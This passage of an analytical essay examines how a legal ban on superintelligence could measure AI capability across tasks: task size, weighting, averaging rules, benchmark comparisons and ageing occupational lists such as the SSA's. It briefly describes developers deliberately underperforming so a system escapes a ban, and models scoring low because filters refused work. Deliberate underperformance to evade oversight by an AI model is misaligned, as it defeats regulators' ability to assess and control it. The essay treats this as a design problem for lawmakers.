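The simplest remedy is to name an existing standard, such as the task statements in one release of O*NET. If the 100 tasks in the worked example came from that release, the answer would be 95%, and neither the company nor the prosecutor could split or merge tasks after seeing the results.

But fixing the unit doesn't make 95% a better answer than 65.5% or 99.0%, because fixing the second or third list in advance would have given an equally stable definition. Task statements also vary in size within O*NET. The interviewers' statement covers everything from old records to the census, while other statements describe a single routine action. A system that was good at the finely divided kinds of work would score higher for that reason alone.

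### Weighting by human time

A drafter could instead weight each task by the time people spend on it. If each of the 100 tasks takes an hour, the system fails at five hours of work out of 100. It still fails at five hours if those five tasks are split into 50 six-minute tasks or merged into one five-hour task, so the share of work it can do is 95% on all three lists.

This works only if the system fails every part of a failed task. If it can do nine of the ten steps in each, splitting reduces the failures from five hours to half an hour and raises the share to 99.5%. Partial credit solves this problem. Let $t_i$ be the human time for task $i$ and $s_i$ the fraction of that time for which the system can do the work. The share is then

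$$C = \frac{\sum_i t_i\, s_i}{\sum_i t_i},$$

which is 99.5% whether the drafter lists five long tasks or 50 short ones.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) uses a rubric that could supply such figures. For each O*NET task, a language model estimates how many minutes a competent person typically needs to do it once, and what percentage of the working time an AI agent could take over. A regulator would also need to know how often people do each task, because a two-minute task repeated all day takes up more of the year than a two-day task done once. O*NET records frequency only in broad categories. Economists have started estimating the missing figures, as in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), but a defendant facing prison could reasonably object to a language model's guess.

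Partial credit also gives a system that can do nine steps out of ten 90% of the credit for a task it can't finish. That may be fair in a study of how much labour AI could save, but the test in S. 2938 is whether a system matches human performance, and a surgeon who can do everything except stop the bleeding does not match other surgeons. Measuring the steps separately would also miss errors that build up over a long chain of steps.

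### Requiring success on whole jobs

The third remedy is to credit a system only for the jobs it can do in full. Suppose the 100 tasks belong to five jobs with 20 tasks each. If all five failures are in one job, the system can do four of the five jobs, or 80%. Splitting or merging the failed tasks doesn't change that share, because the system still can't do the fifth job. But if there is one failure in each job, the system can do 0% of the jobs. A system that outperformed people at 95% of their work would then be legal under any threshold.

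The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a definition that is less strict about single failures. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The 90% threshold brings back the original problem, as the last row of the table shows. All the rows assume that the five failures are in the same job and that the system fails every part of a failed task.

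| Rule | Original 100 tasks | Each failure split into ten | Failures merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count tasks equally | 95% | 65.5% | 99.0% |
| Weight by human time | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Count whole jobs | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| At least 90% of tasks in every job | fails, with 75% in the worst job | fails, with 23% | passes, with 94% |

If the system instead fails one task in each job, it passes 19 out of 20 in every job and meets the 90% requirement. Splitting each failed task into ten failed tasks lowers the pass rate to 19 out of 29, or 65.5%, so the system no longer qualifies.

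Jobs also vary in breadth. O*NET lists cardiologists and neurologists separately but has a single entry for lawyers, so under a "most jobs" rule, failing at medicine would count against a system more than failing at law. The institute avoids this by requiring success in every occupation, so it doesn't matter how many entries a field has. But a developer could easily evade a ban that used this rule by making sure its system was bad at one job.

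## Where the views part: how tasks are weighted and combined

After setting the size of a task, a drafter must decide how much each task counts and how to combine the results. These choices can determine whether a system with uneven abilities counts as superintelligent. Anyone who knows roughly where such a system is weak can choose weights that produce the answer they want before an evaluator runs any tests.

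### One system, four results

Suppose evaluators test a system in five domains and score each by the share of tasks on which the system reaches human level. It scores 1.0 in software, 1.0 in accounting, 0.9 in drafting contracts, 0.6 in teaching and 0.1 in childcare. The law applies to any system with an overall score of at least 0.90, which is one reading of "essentially all".

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Does the law apply? |
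|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 5 | 0.72 | no |
| Wage-like weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.225 + 0.048 + 0.002 | about 0.93 | yes |
| Geometric mean | fifth root of 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 | about 0.56 | no |
| Lowest score | childcare | 0.10 | no |

The system falls under the law only with the wage-like weights. These give childcare just 2% of the total because it pays so badly, so failing at nine-tenths of it lowers the system's score by less than two percentage points. Even with these weights, the result depends on the averaging rule, since a geometric mean gives about 0.89, which is too low.

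When drafters set the weights, they decide how much failure the law will allow, without any particular system in view. If a domain has weight $w$, a system that scores 0 there and 1 everywhere else has an average of $1 - w$. With a threshold of 0.90, that system still qualifies if $w$ is 0.10 or less. Under the wage-like weights, teaching and childcare have a combined weight of exactly 0.10, so a system that was useless at both would count as superintelligent if it was perfect at the other three. Under equal weights, complete failure at either one would exclude it.

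### How far weights can move a score

Weights can move an average only so far. If $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and the weights are not negative and sum to 1, then

$$\min_i s_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i s_i \;\le\; \max_i s_i.$$

The weighted average cannot exceed the highest score. Raising every score to the highest one would not lower the average, and because the weights sum to 1, the average would then equal that score. By the same reasoning, the average cannot fall below the lowest score. Putting all the weight on the best or worst domain makes the average equal that domain's score, and gradually shifting the weight from the worst to the best produces every value in between.

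Weights can therefore change whether a system qualifies as superintelligent only when the threshold lies between the system's lowest and highest scores. The imaginary system's scores run from 0.10 to 1.0, so thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90 both fall within that range.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their ten psychometric domains. GPT-4's best score was 80%, in general knowledge, so no choice of weights could raise its overall score to 90%. GPT-5's scores ranged from 0% for storing long-term memories to 100% for mathematics, so a drafter could give it any overall score by choosing the weights.

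Dropping a domain has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* keeps only five domains from the same psychological theory. If a drafter kept five of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and weighted them equally, GPT-5 could score anywhere from 30% to 84%, depending on which five. The lists producing the lowest and highest scores would both have equal weights and a respectable origin in psychology.

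### Averages that penalise weakness

An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. The main alternatives belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, weak domains lower the result more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at $p = -1$ (about 0.34 for the five-domain system) and approaches the lowest score as $p$ goes to minus infinity. As $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches the highest score, which is the rule in an outcome definition when success at a single dangerous task is enough.

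Every power mean lies between the lowest and highest scores, so changing the averaging rule has the same limits as changing the weights. If all of a system's scores are on the same side of the threshold, a drafter cannot change whether it meets the definition by choosing a different averaging rule.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati of KAUST, a Saudi university, argues that measuring general intelligence requires a stricter rule than the arithmetic mean. Human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs a memory that lasts. In engineering, too, the weakest part often limits the whole machine. Fourati took the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58, and recombined them using several power means, each with a different exponent $p$. To avoid choosing one value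 of $p$, he also averaged the results over all values from −1 to 1.

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to geometric ($p = 0.5$) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over $p$ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 falls from "most" to less than a quarter even though none of its domain scores change. However, the exact figures in the lower half of the table mean very little. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, and its average over all values of $p$ would have been about 36% instead of 24%. Nobody can measure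 whether a system has a millionth of a human memory, so a court would in effect be relying on an arbitrary constant.

He also considers an imaginary successor whose memory storage improves from 0% to 30% and nothing else changes. The arithmetic mean rises by three points. The geometric mean, which is meant to reward balance, rises from 16% to about 55%, and more than half of that gain comes from the first percentage point of memory, when the system can still remember almost nothing.

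The same choice comes up inside each domain. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got 70% even though it scored zero on one of the five subtests. A geometric mean of the same five results gives 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal weights. In hearing, equal weights alone lower GPT-5's score from 60% to 33%, because recognising speech no longer counts four times as much as keeping a beat. If the subtests counted equally in every domain and the domains were still averaged arithmetically, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 53%, which is still "most".

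As outside support, Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the scores depend on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set might have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

The argument about dependence is better, but GPT-5's full marks in mathematics without any lasting memory suggest that it applies less to machines than to people. The lack of memory matters more on projects that take weeks, but a regulator who cared about such projects could test systems on them directly instead of inferring failure from a low average.

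Some test designers already use strict rules on a smaller scale. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a legal test called Harvey LAB-AA gives zero on its main measure to any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI reports that its new Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. This measure is much stricter than average accuracy, since a system with a 90% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt would succeed on all five only 59% of the time.

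A strict rule works well for testing a company's claim to have built AGI, because the company wants a high score and may be tempted to hide a weakness behind its strengths. Under a ban, a developer may fail tests on purpose, and a strict rule makes the ban easy to evade. For example, a system might be perfect in ten equally weighted domains, with the threshold set at 0.90, and its developer might be willing to sacrifice one domain, such as music, to keep the rest. Under the arithmetic mean, even a zero in music leaves the system at 0.90, so the ban still applies. Under the geometric mean, the system escapes the ban once its music score falls below about 0.35. Under the lowest-score rule, it escapes with a music score of 0.89.

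### When tasks disagree about which system is better

The choice of averaging rule can also change which of two systems ranks higher. Fourati lists the results of four models on 17 tests of coding, mathematics, general knowledge and other skills. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 58% to 57%) but a lower geometric mean (about 40% to 42%). The order changes because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of how well a model understands a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both means.

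Benchmark researchers have found the ordinary average hard to justify. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that averaging treats all tasks' scores as the same kind of measurement. A ten-point gain may be large on a translation scale but very small on a quiz. The paper instead treats tasks as voters and systems as candidates. It uses voting rules to re-rank systems on three benchmarks, and examines what happens when some scores are missing or when users care about some tasks more than others.

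Voting has its own difficulties. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no procedure can always combine voters' rankings into one complete ranking and meet a few modest conditions. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies these conditions to tests of algorithms, treating tasks as voters and algorithms as candidates. If every task ranks one algorithm above another, the overall ranking should too, and no single task should determine the result. Arrow also required the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two.

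A common points system breaks that last condition. Suppose system A beats system B on three tasks and B beats A on two, so A is ahead. Then a third company releases system C. On A's three tasks the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B now leads A by seven points to six, although neither system has changed.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions under which this problem disappears. One is that the models can be arranged along a single line so that each measure ranks one point on it highest and ranks models lower the further they are from that point. If the line runs from small models to large ones, a measure of speed might rank small models highest, a measure of accuracy large ones, and a measure that balances the two mid-sized ones. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. The paper checks how often three standard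 measures fit such a line across the subjects of a large multiple-choice exam. It also cites Zhang and Hardt (2024), who found a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, the less stable its overall ranking is.

That is awkward for a definition of superintelligence, which needs diverse tasks to test breadth. But Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for the bills, because it concerns rankings of three or more candidates, and a "most tasks" definition compares only two, the system and human beings. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the candidates alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. With tasks as the voters, this is an argument for equal weights, provided the tasks deserve equal treatment. May's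 theorem doesn't help decide which tasks to count.

Arrow's problem would return if a law defined a banned system by its place in a ranking, such as one better than every model released before 2027. Weights would then matter unless one system led on everything. The company Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering, built from tasks in O*NET. Within each field, a skill's weight depends on how often it comes up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 led all of these indices in July 2026, so it would have ranked first however the fields were weighted. Several lower-ranked models changed places from one field to the next, so their overall order would have depended on the weights.

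### One claim under several definitions

The choice of combining rule also helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies different kinds of definition to the simplified claim that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

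| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance than humans on tasks | can certify it | if the chosen tasks are broad enough and the system really does better |
| Economic substitution | undetermined | needs evidence that AI can replace workers widely |
| Levels of capability | not certified | DeepMind researchers placed the systems at "Emerging", the first level |
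| Psychometric | not certified | the systems do not match an educated adult in every domain |
| Speed of learning new skills | not certified | the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles |
| Refusal to define AGI by a threshold | no yes-or-no answer | intelligence depends on what people value |

The performance and psychometric definitions both compare AI with a well-educated adult, though Aguilera Briones notes that the performance definition leaves open how to apply this standard. The two differ partly in how they combine results across tasks. The performance definition counts the tasks on which a system beats the adult, while the psychometric definition requires the system to match the adult on every task, so its lowest score decides the result. GPT-5 could therefore pass one and fail the other on the same test results.

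The preprint demonstrates a method that nobody has tested independently. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, rated them and applied them to the claim himself. He also tried grouping the definitions by whether they count results or the capacity to produce them, and the disagreement remained. He concedes that a second grouping by the same author is not an independent check. Someone else using the method might rate the definitions differently.

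Some of the evidence is also out of date. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles behind the 24% figure, requires a system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 and completed 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person who finished them. A definition based on learning new skills might now lead to a different conclusion, although the organisation that runs the test says a near-perfect score on a limited set of closed games does not prove AGI.

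OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim when the company released Astra. Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". His reasons were that such models solve mathematical problems that had been open for a century, and that people can use them to speed up the economy and improve their own lives. This argument rests only on the models' best results. It would be good evidence under a law that required a single extraordinary ability, but poor evidence under one that required ability across many tasks.

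### The latest results side by side

The table gives the latest published results for the measures of ability and work discussed so far, plus ARC-AGI-3 and a new test called GDPx.

| Measure | System and date | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | GPT-5, 2025 | 57% | points for matching a well-educated adult |
| OECD indicators | best AI of any kind, November 2024 | level 2 or 3 of 5 | stages on the way to full human ability |
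| Observed exposure | Claude, March 2026 | 33% of computing and mathematical work | tasks for which people use AI |
| GDPval | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 | 74% | wins and ties against a professional |
| Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 1,890 points | performance against other models |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | projects a client would accept |
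| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model | success at unfamiliar games |
| GDPx | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 12% | long work assignments in 11 fields |

The percentages in this column are not comparable with one another. GDPval's 74% and GDPx's 12% come from different models, tasks and marking rules, so the gap does not mean that AI got worse between February and November. GDPval's prompts contain everything a model needs. In GDPx, made by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a model may have to search thousands of files for the facts, and each assignment has a default time limit of eight hours.

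A fairer comparison follows one model across several tests. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten psychometric domains, 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A "most tasks" law would have covered it if the law used the psychometric list, but not if it used either list of paid work. An "essentially all" law would not have covered it on any of the three. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes the GDPval figures as the share of cases in which AI did better than an expert, but they include ties. A court applying a law that requires a system to exceed humans would have to exclude those ties.

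Models can also be compared on one test, but only under the same conditions. Astra got its higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. With the standard software, which is used for every company's models, it got 62.7%. A threshold of 0.90 would lie between the two results, so whether the law applied to Astra would depend on which software was used.

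Companies' own announcements can be even harder to use. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval. Without a starting score, that gain doesn't show whether the model is above one half. OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test called Agents' Last Exam, but Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable on only 113, because the organisers had excluded nine on which a different model took over. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, excluding them changed the size of the gap.

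The GDPx results show how weighting affects the ranking of current models. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, each of the 11 domains counts equally, and SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects early AI revenue to come from other fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Excluding cybersecurity, biology and alignment moves Astra from third place to first. SemiAnalysis says safety filters held some models back in those three domains.

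Removing those domains would be a strange choice for a ban, since the dangers are most obvious in cybersecurity and biology, though it might help a customer who wants a model for accounting. A model may also score low in these domains because it refused the work, rather than because it couldn't do it. Someone who removed the filters would then have a more dangerous system than one would expect from the score.

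All the models scored zero in law, so a geometric mean or a lowest-score rule would give every one of them zero. By the range result, different weights could lift Opus 5.5's average above 50% only if it scored above 50% in its best domain. Its average of 12% is compatible with a best score well above 50%, so a regulator would need the separate domain scores to check.

### Minimum weights

One remedy is to require every domain to count for at least a certain amount. If each of $n$ domains must have a weight of at least $m$, the drafter can distribute only the remaining $1 - nm$ freely. The average then lies between

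$$m\sum_i s_i + (1-nm)\min_i s_i \quad\text{and}\quad m\sum_i s_i + (1-nm)\max_i s_i.$$

In the five-domain example, the scores add up to 3.6. A minimum weight of 0.1 per domain leaves half the total weight free. Putting that half on the lowest-scoring domain gives the lowest possible average, 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.41. Putting it on the highest-scoring domain gives the highest, 0.36 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.86. Every permitted weighting therefore gives an average below 0.90, so the answer under an "essentially all" law is always no. The wage-like weights that produced the only yes are not permitted, because the weights for teaching (0.08) and childcare (0.02) are below the minimum.

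With the same minimum weight, this system could score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.86, so whether it passes the 0.50 threshold of a "most tasks" law still depends on the weights chosen. The minimum would have to be above about 0.13 to guarantee that it passes. GPT-5 scores 57% on the ten psychometric domains when they are weighted equally, but a minimum weight of 0.05 allows scores from 28.5% to 78.5%. Its score is guaranteed to exceed 50% only if every domain's weight is at least about 0.088, close to the equal weight of 0.1.

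The effect of a minimum weight also depends on how the drafter divides the domains. Suppose someone merges teaching and childcare into "work with children" and gives it their average score of 0.35. With the four domains that remain and the same minimum of 0.1, the highest permitted average is about 0.93, so the system could again meet the definition. A law with minimum weights would therefore have to fix the list of domains too.

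A minimum weight for each domain also suits some laws better than others. It makes sense in a law about general ability, because it stops anyone from reducing a domain to almost nothing. But if the law is about keeping AI under human control, there is no good reason for childcare to count for at least 10%. The minimum would help a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion stay outside the ban because it was bad at childcare.

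### Publishing the range

An evaluator could instead report the range of results under all permitted weights. The system qualifies if the lowest result is above the threshold and does not qualify if the highest is below it. If the threshold lies between them, the evidence is inconclusive, and the law has to specify what happens next.

That can reasonably differ from one legal setting to another. In a criminal trial, where the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, the court could use the lowest result. An agency deciding whether to inspect a laboratory could use the highest, because an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than an unjust prison sentence. With a minimum weight of 0.1 and a "most tasks" definition, the agency would inspect the five-domain system, but the court would not send its makers to prison.

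A range does not show whether its extremes are typical, so an evaluator could also report the proportion of weightings that put the system above the threshold. If all combinations of weights are equally likely and no domain has a minimum weight, about 92% of them put the five-domain system above 0.50 and only about 7% put it above 0.90. These proportions are more informative than a range of 0.10 to 1.0, but they still depend on a choice about weights. Treating all combinations as equally likely gives an average result of 0.72, exactly what equal weights give. Anyone who thought wages or dangers should matter more would want to make some combinations likelier than others.

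A published range would at least make it hard to hide that a verdict depends on unusual weights. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* warns GDPx's readers that an overall score can hide specialization. For much the same reason, Aguilera Briones refuses to combine his five ratings of each definition into one number.

### Agreement between several task sets

The last remedy is to test a system on several lists and act only if the results agree. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* allows a partial ranking of algorithms, in which some pairs have no order. A regulator could similarly classify a system as superintelligent if it passed on every list, clear it if it failed on every list, and otherwise leave it unclassified.

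Requiring every list to agree would have worked for GPT-5 under an "essentially all" definition, because the psychometric list and both lists of paid work give the same result. Under a "most tasks" definition, it would have left GPT-5 unclassified. It is also another lowest-score rule, so a developer could escape the definition if its system failed just one list. Requiring two lists out of three would make that harder, but the drafter would have to defend weighting the lists equally.

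Agreement is strong evidence only if the lists are reasonably independent, and many are not. OpenAI used O*NET to choose the occupations in GDPval, and Artificial Analysis used it to build its industry indices. Artificial Analysis also includes a version of GDPval among the ten tests in its main index, according to its *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. If a system did well on GDPval, the industry indices and the main index, a court would partly be counting the same evidence three times. The ten psychometric domains and the Remote Labor Index have less in common, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

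## Where the views part: who writes the list and when it may change

Even if everyone agreed on the size and weight of every task, a fixed list would go out of date as people take up new kinds of work and give up old ones. But whoever has the power to change the list can make a lawful AI system illegal, or an illegal one lawful, without any change to the system itself. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, such a change could decide whether someone faces up to 20 years in prison.

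American officials have long faced the first problem. They still consult a list of jobs that the government last revised in 1991 when they decide whether people are disabled.

### A disability test based on old jobs

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to adults who cannot work because of a lasting illness or injury. Some conditions are so severe that medical evidence settles the claim. In other cases, officials ask whether the claimant could still do a job she has held in the past five years. If she could not, they ask whether her health, age, education and experience would allow her to do any other work that "exists in significant numbers in the national economy". Such work counts even if there are no vacancies or no such jobs near her home.

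According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025), the last question accounted for 35.8% of refusals in the main insurance program for applications made in 2022. In the program for people on low incomes, it accounted for 44.2% of refusals to adults.

To answer it, officials mainly use the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor. *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication* says it has 12,761 titles. Department of Labor analysts wrote the entries after visiting typical workplaces, and most date from 1977. The SSA also has tables from 1978 that settle some claims outright. These recognise about 200 unskilled occupations that people can do sitting down, a figure from a 1966 supplement to an earlier edition of the dictionary. If a claimant doesn't fit the tables, officials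 can generally refuse benefits by naming three occupations that she could still do.

A few old entries can therefore decide a case. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Efforts to Develop its Own Source* (2018) describes a man with diabetes, a thyroid disorder and varicose veins who could no longer work as a night watchman or on an assembly line. In 2013 officials refused his claim because he could do other work, such as collecting tolls. The number of toll collectors had been falling since 1991, and the Inspector General thought there might no longer have been a significant number. The dictionary also included lift operators but not web designers.

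Under the rule about past jobs, if a claimant can do a job she used to have, officials need not ask whether that job still exists. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 2003 in the case of Pauline Thomas, a former lift operator.

### Eighteen years of trying to replace it

O*NET was the obvious replacement, since the Department of Labor created it in 1998 to succeed the dictionary, but the SSA studied it and turned it down. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, O*NET did not describe physical demands in a way that matched medical records, so officials could not easily compare a patient's limits with a job's requirements. The SSA also found that it lacked information about mental demands. O*NET does rate cognitive abilities, but an official cannot tell from a rating for deductive reasoning whether someone who can follow only simple instructions could do the job.

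In 2008 the SSA decided to build its own list and appointed a panel of outside experts, including psychologists, doctors and claimants' representatives. In 2012 Congress's auditors found that most of the panel lacked the scientific and technical background to guide the project. The SSA dissolved the panel and paid the Bureau of Labor Statistics to run a survey instead. The SSA had planned to start using the new system in 2016, then in 2020. By 2024 it had committed more than $300 million to the project, and the Bureau had published data on 477 occupations, this time including mental demands.

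The main obstacle now is the SSA's own rules, which use the dictionary's terms for skill and physical effort. Rewriting those rules would change who gets benefits, and the Congressional Research Service points out that claimants could either gain or lose. A claimant who can't do any job in the dictionary would lose her benefits if she could do a modern one, while someone who can do only jobs that have disappeared would gain them.

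Both parties in Congress wanted newer data, but the SSA bundled the update with a plan to change how age counts in disability claims. Critics said the plan would cut off hundreds of thousands of people. According to Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025), the administration abandoned the whole package in November 2025, and the head of the SSA gave no date for the update. One lawyer for disabled claimants said stopping the package was worth the delay.

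The old dictionary is still in use. The Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agenda published in July omits the package. The Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* says that the replacement is still in development and that the current round of the survey lasts eight years, to save money. On 28 October 2026 the SSA reorganised its instructions for deciding whether claimants can do other work, but Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) notes that a 1996 ruling on the subject remains in effect.

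A list of tasks in a ban on superintelligence could become hard to change in the same way. Companies would build their compliance rules around its terms, and every proposed update would create winners and losers who could delay it. Much more money would also be at stake than with a disability benefit.

### Removing old entries

The Social Security Administration made a smaller change in June 2024, when it told officials to stop refusing benefits on the grounds that a claimant could do any of 114 occupations, less than 1% of those in the dictionary. Its *Isolated Occupations We Will Not Use to Support a “Not Disabled” Finding* explains that staff divided the country into nine regions and looked for occupational categories with fewer than 1,000 employees in every region in each year from 2020 to 2022. They found 35, which matched the 114 occupations in the dictionary.

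The removed occupations include telegrapher and reptile farmer, but also astronomer, historian, oral surgeon and nuclear reactor operator. The last four are rare rather than obsolete, so it makes sense not to tell a claimant to take one of those jobs. But their rarity would not justify dropping them from a definition of superintelligence, because they involve some of the most demanding thinking that anyone is paid to do.

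The Social Security Administration's *Guidance Regarding the Citation of Certain Occupations at Step Five* requires evidence from an expert for another 13 occupations, including nut sorter, microfilm processor and dance hall host. The evidence must show that enough of the jobs still exist and that the claimant could do them the way people do them today.

Since January 2025 experts have had more freedom to use newer sources, but this brings back the problem of task size. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Ruling, SSR 24-3p* (2024), one modern category for inspectors, testers and sorters matches 782 entries in the dictionary. In one of the ruling's examples, an expert estimates, partly from experience, that 1.3 million of 3,325,050 fast-food and counter jobs belong to one of six old entries. That estimate may be good enough for a benefits claim, but a defendant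 facing prison would want to know how the expert reached it.

If a regulator used the same test of rarity for AI, it would also remove the jobs that AI had taken over. Suppose a system outperforms people at 60 of 100 equally weighted jobs, a coverage share of 60%. Employers then replace nearly all the workers in 30 of those 60 jobs, and the regulator removes the 30 because hardly anyone still does them. The system's share falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%, so it no longer counts as superintelligent under a "most tasks" definition. A statute could prevent this by forbidding the regulator to remove a task because machines do it.

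### How fast a list ages

The economists David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had types of jobs that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles. "Artificial intelligence specialist", for example, first appeared in the 2000 edition. They had to estimate the share because the census counts workers by broader occupation, not by individual title.

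If Congress had frozen a list in 1940, a system that could do all the work on it but nothing invented since would have scored 100% in 2018, even though it could do only 40% of the work people did that year. A system that could do only the other 60%, the newer work, would have scored zero.

If new work appeared at a steady rate over those 78 years, the share of current work that a list still covers after $t$ years is

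$$0.4^{\,t/78}.$$

On this assumption, a list would miss about 11% of current work after ten years and half of it after 59. A "most tasks" definition could therefore work for decades without an updated list. An "essentially all" definition could not if it means 95%, because the list would miss 5% of current work in less than five years. A ban with that threshold would need updates at least as often as every five to ten years, the schedule the Bureau of Labor Statistics found sufficient for the job requirements data used in disability claims.

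These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a new job title doesn't always mean a new task. A sommelier, for example, does much the same work as a wine waiter did in 1940. But the rate could rise if companies reorganise their work around AI, and it is hard to predict from 78 years of history how fast that might happen.

### When automation makes a task cheap

A list weighted by current economic value has a different problem because when machines take over a task, its price usually falls, and so does its weight. Farming made up about 41% of American jobs in 1900 and under 2% in 2000. People still needed food, but machines did more of the work, and a list weighted by jobs in 2000 would have given machines very little credit for farming.

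Suppose a system outperforms people at work that accounts for $60 of every $100 customers spend. Once companies use it, the price of that work drops by 90% and customers buy twice as much, so they spend $12 on it. If they still spend $40 on everything else, the system's share of spending falls from 60% to 12/52, or 23%, even though the system is no less capable.

In general, let $a$ be the system's share at the original prices, and let $r$ be the new spending on the automated work divided by the old spending. If spending on the remaining work stays the same, the share at current prices is

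$$C = \frac{ra}{ra + 1 - a}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.2. The table shows the result for more capable systems.

| Share at original prices | Share at current prices |
|---|---|
| 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 95% |

With $r$ at 0.2, a system has to do about 83% of the original work to count for half of current spending. If prices fall until $r$ is 0.01, it has to do 99%. Each advance in AI can therefore raise the share of work required. Wage weights are worse, because a task that no human is paid to do has no weight. The system would get credit only for tasks that employers had not yet handed over to it, and might never reach "most".

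Prices fall only after companies deploy a system, so a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would still be judged by the old weights. A court using the weights would be misled mainly if progress were gradual and each generation of AI had lowered the price of what the next one achieved.

But if demand grows by more than prices fall, $r$ is above 1 and the automated work gains weight. Generative AI and creative work on Upwork gained weight this way, even though each contract paid less.

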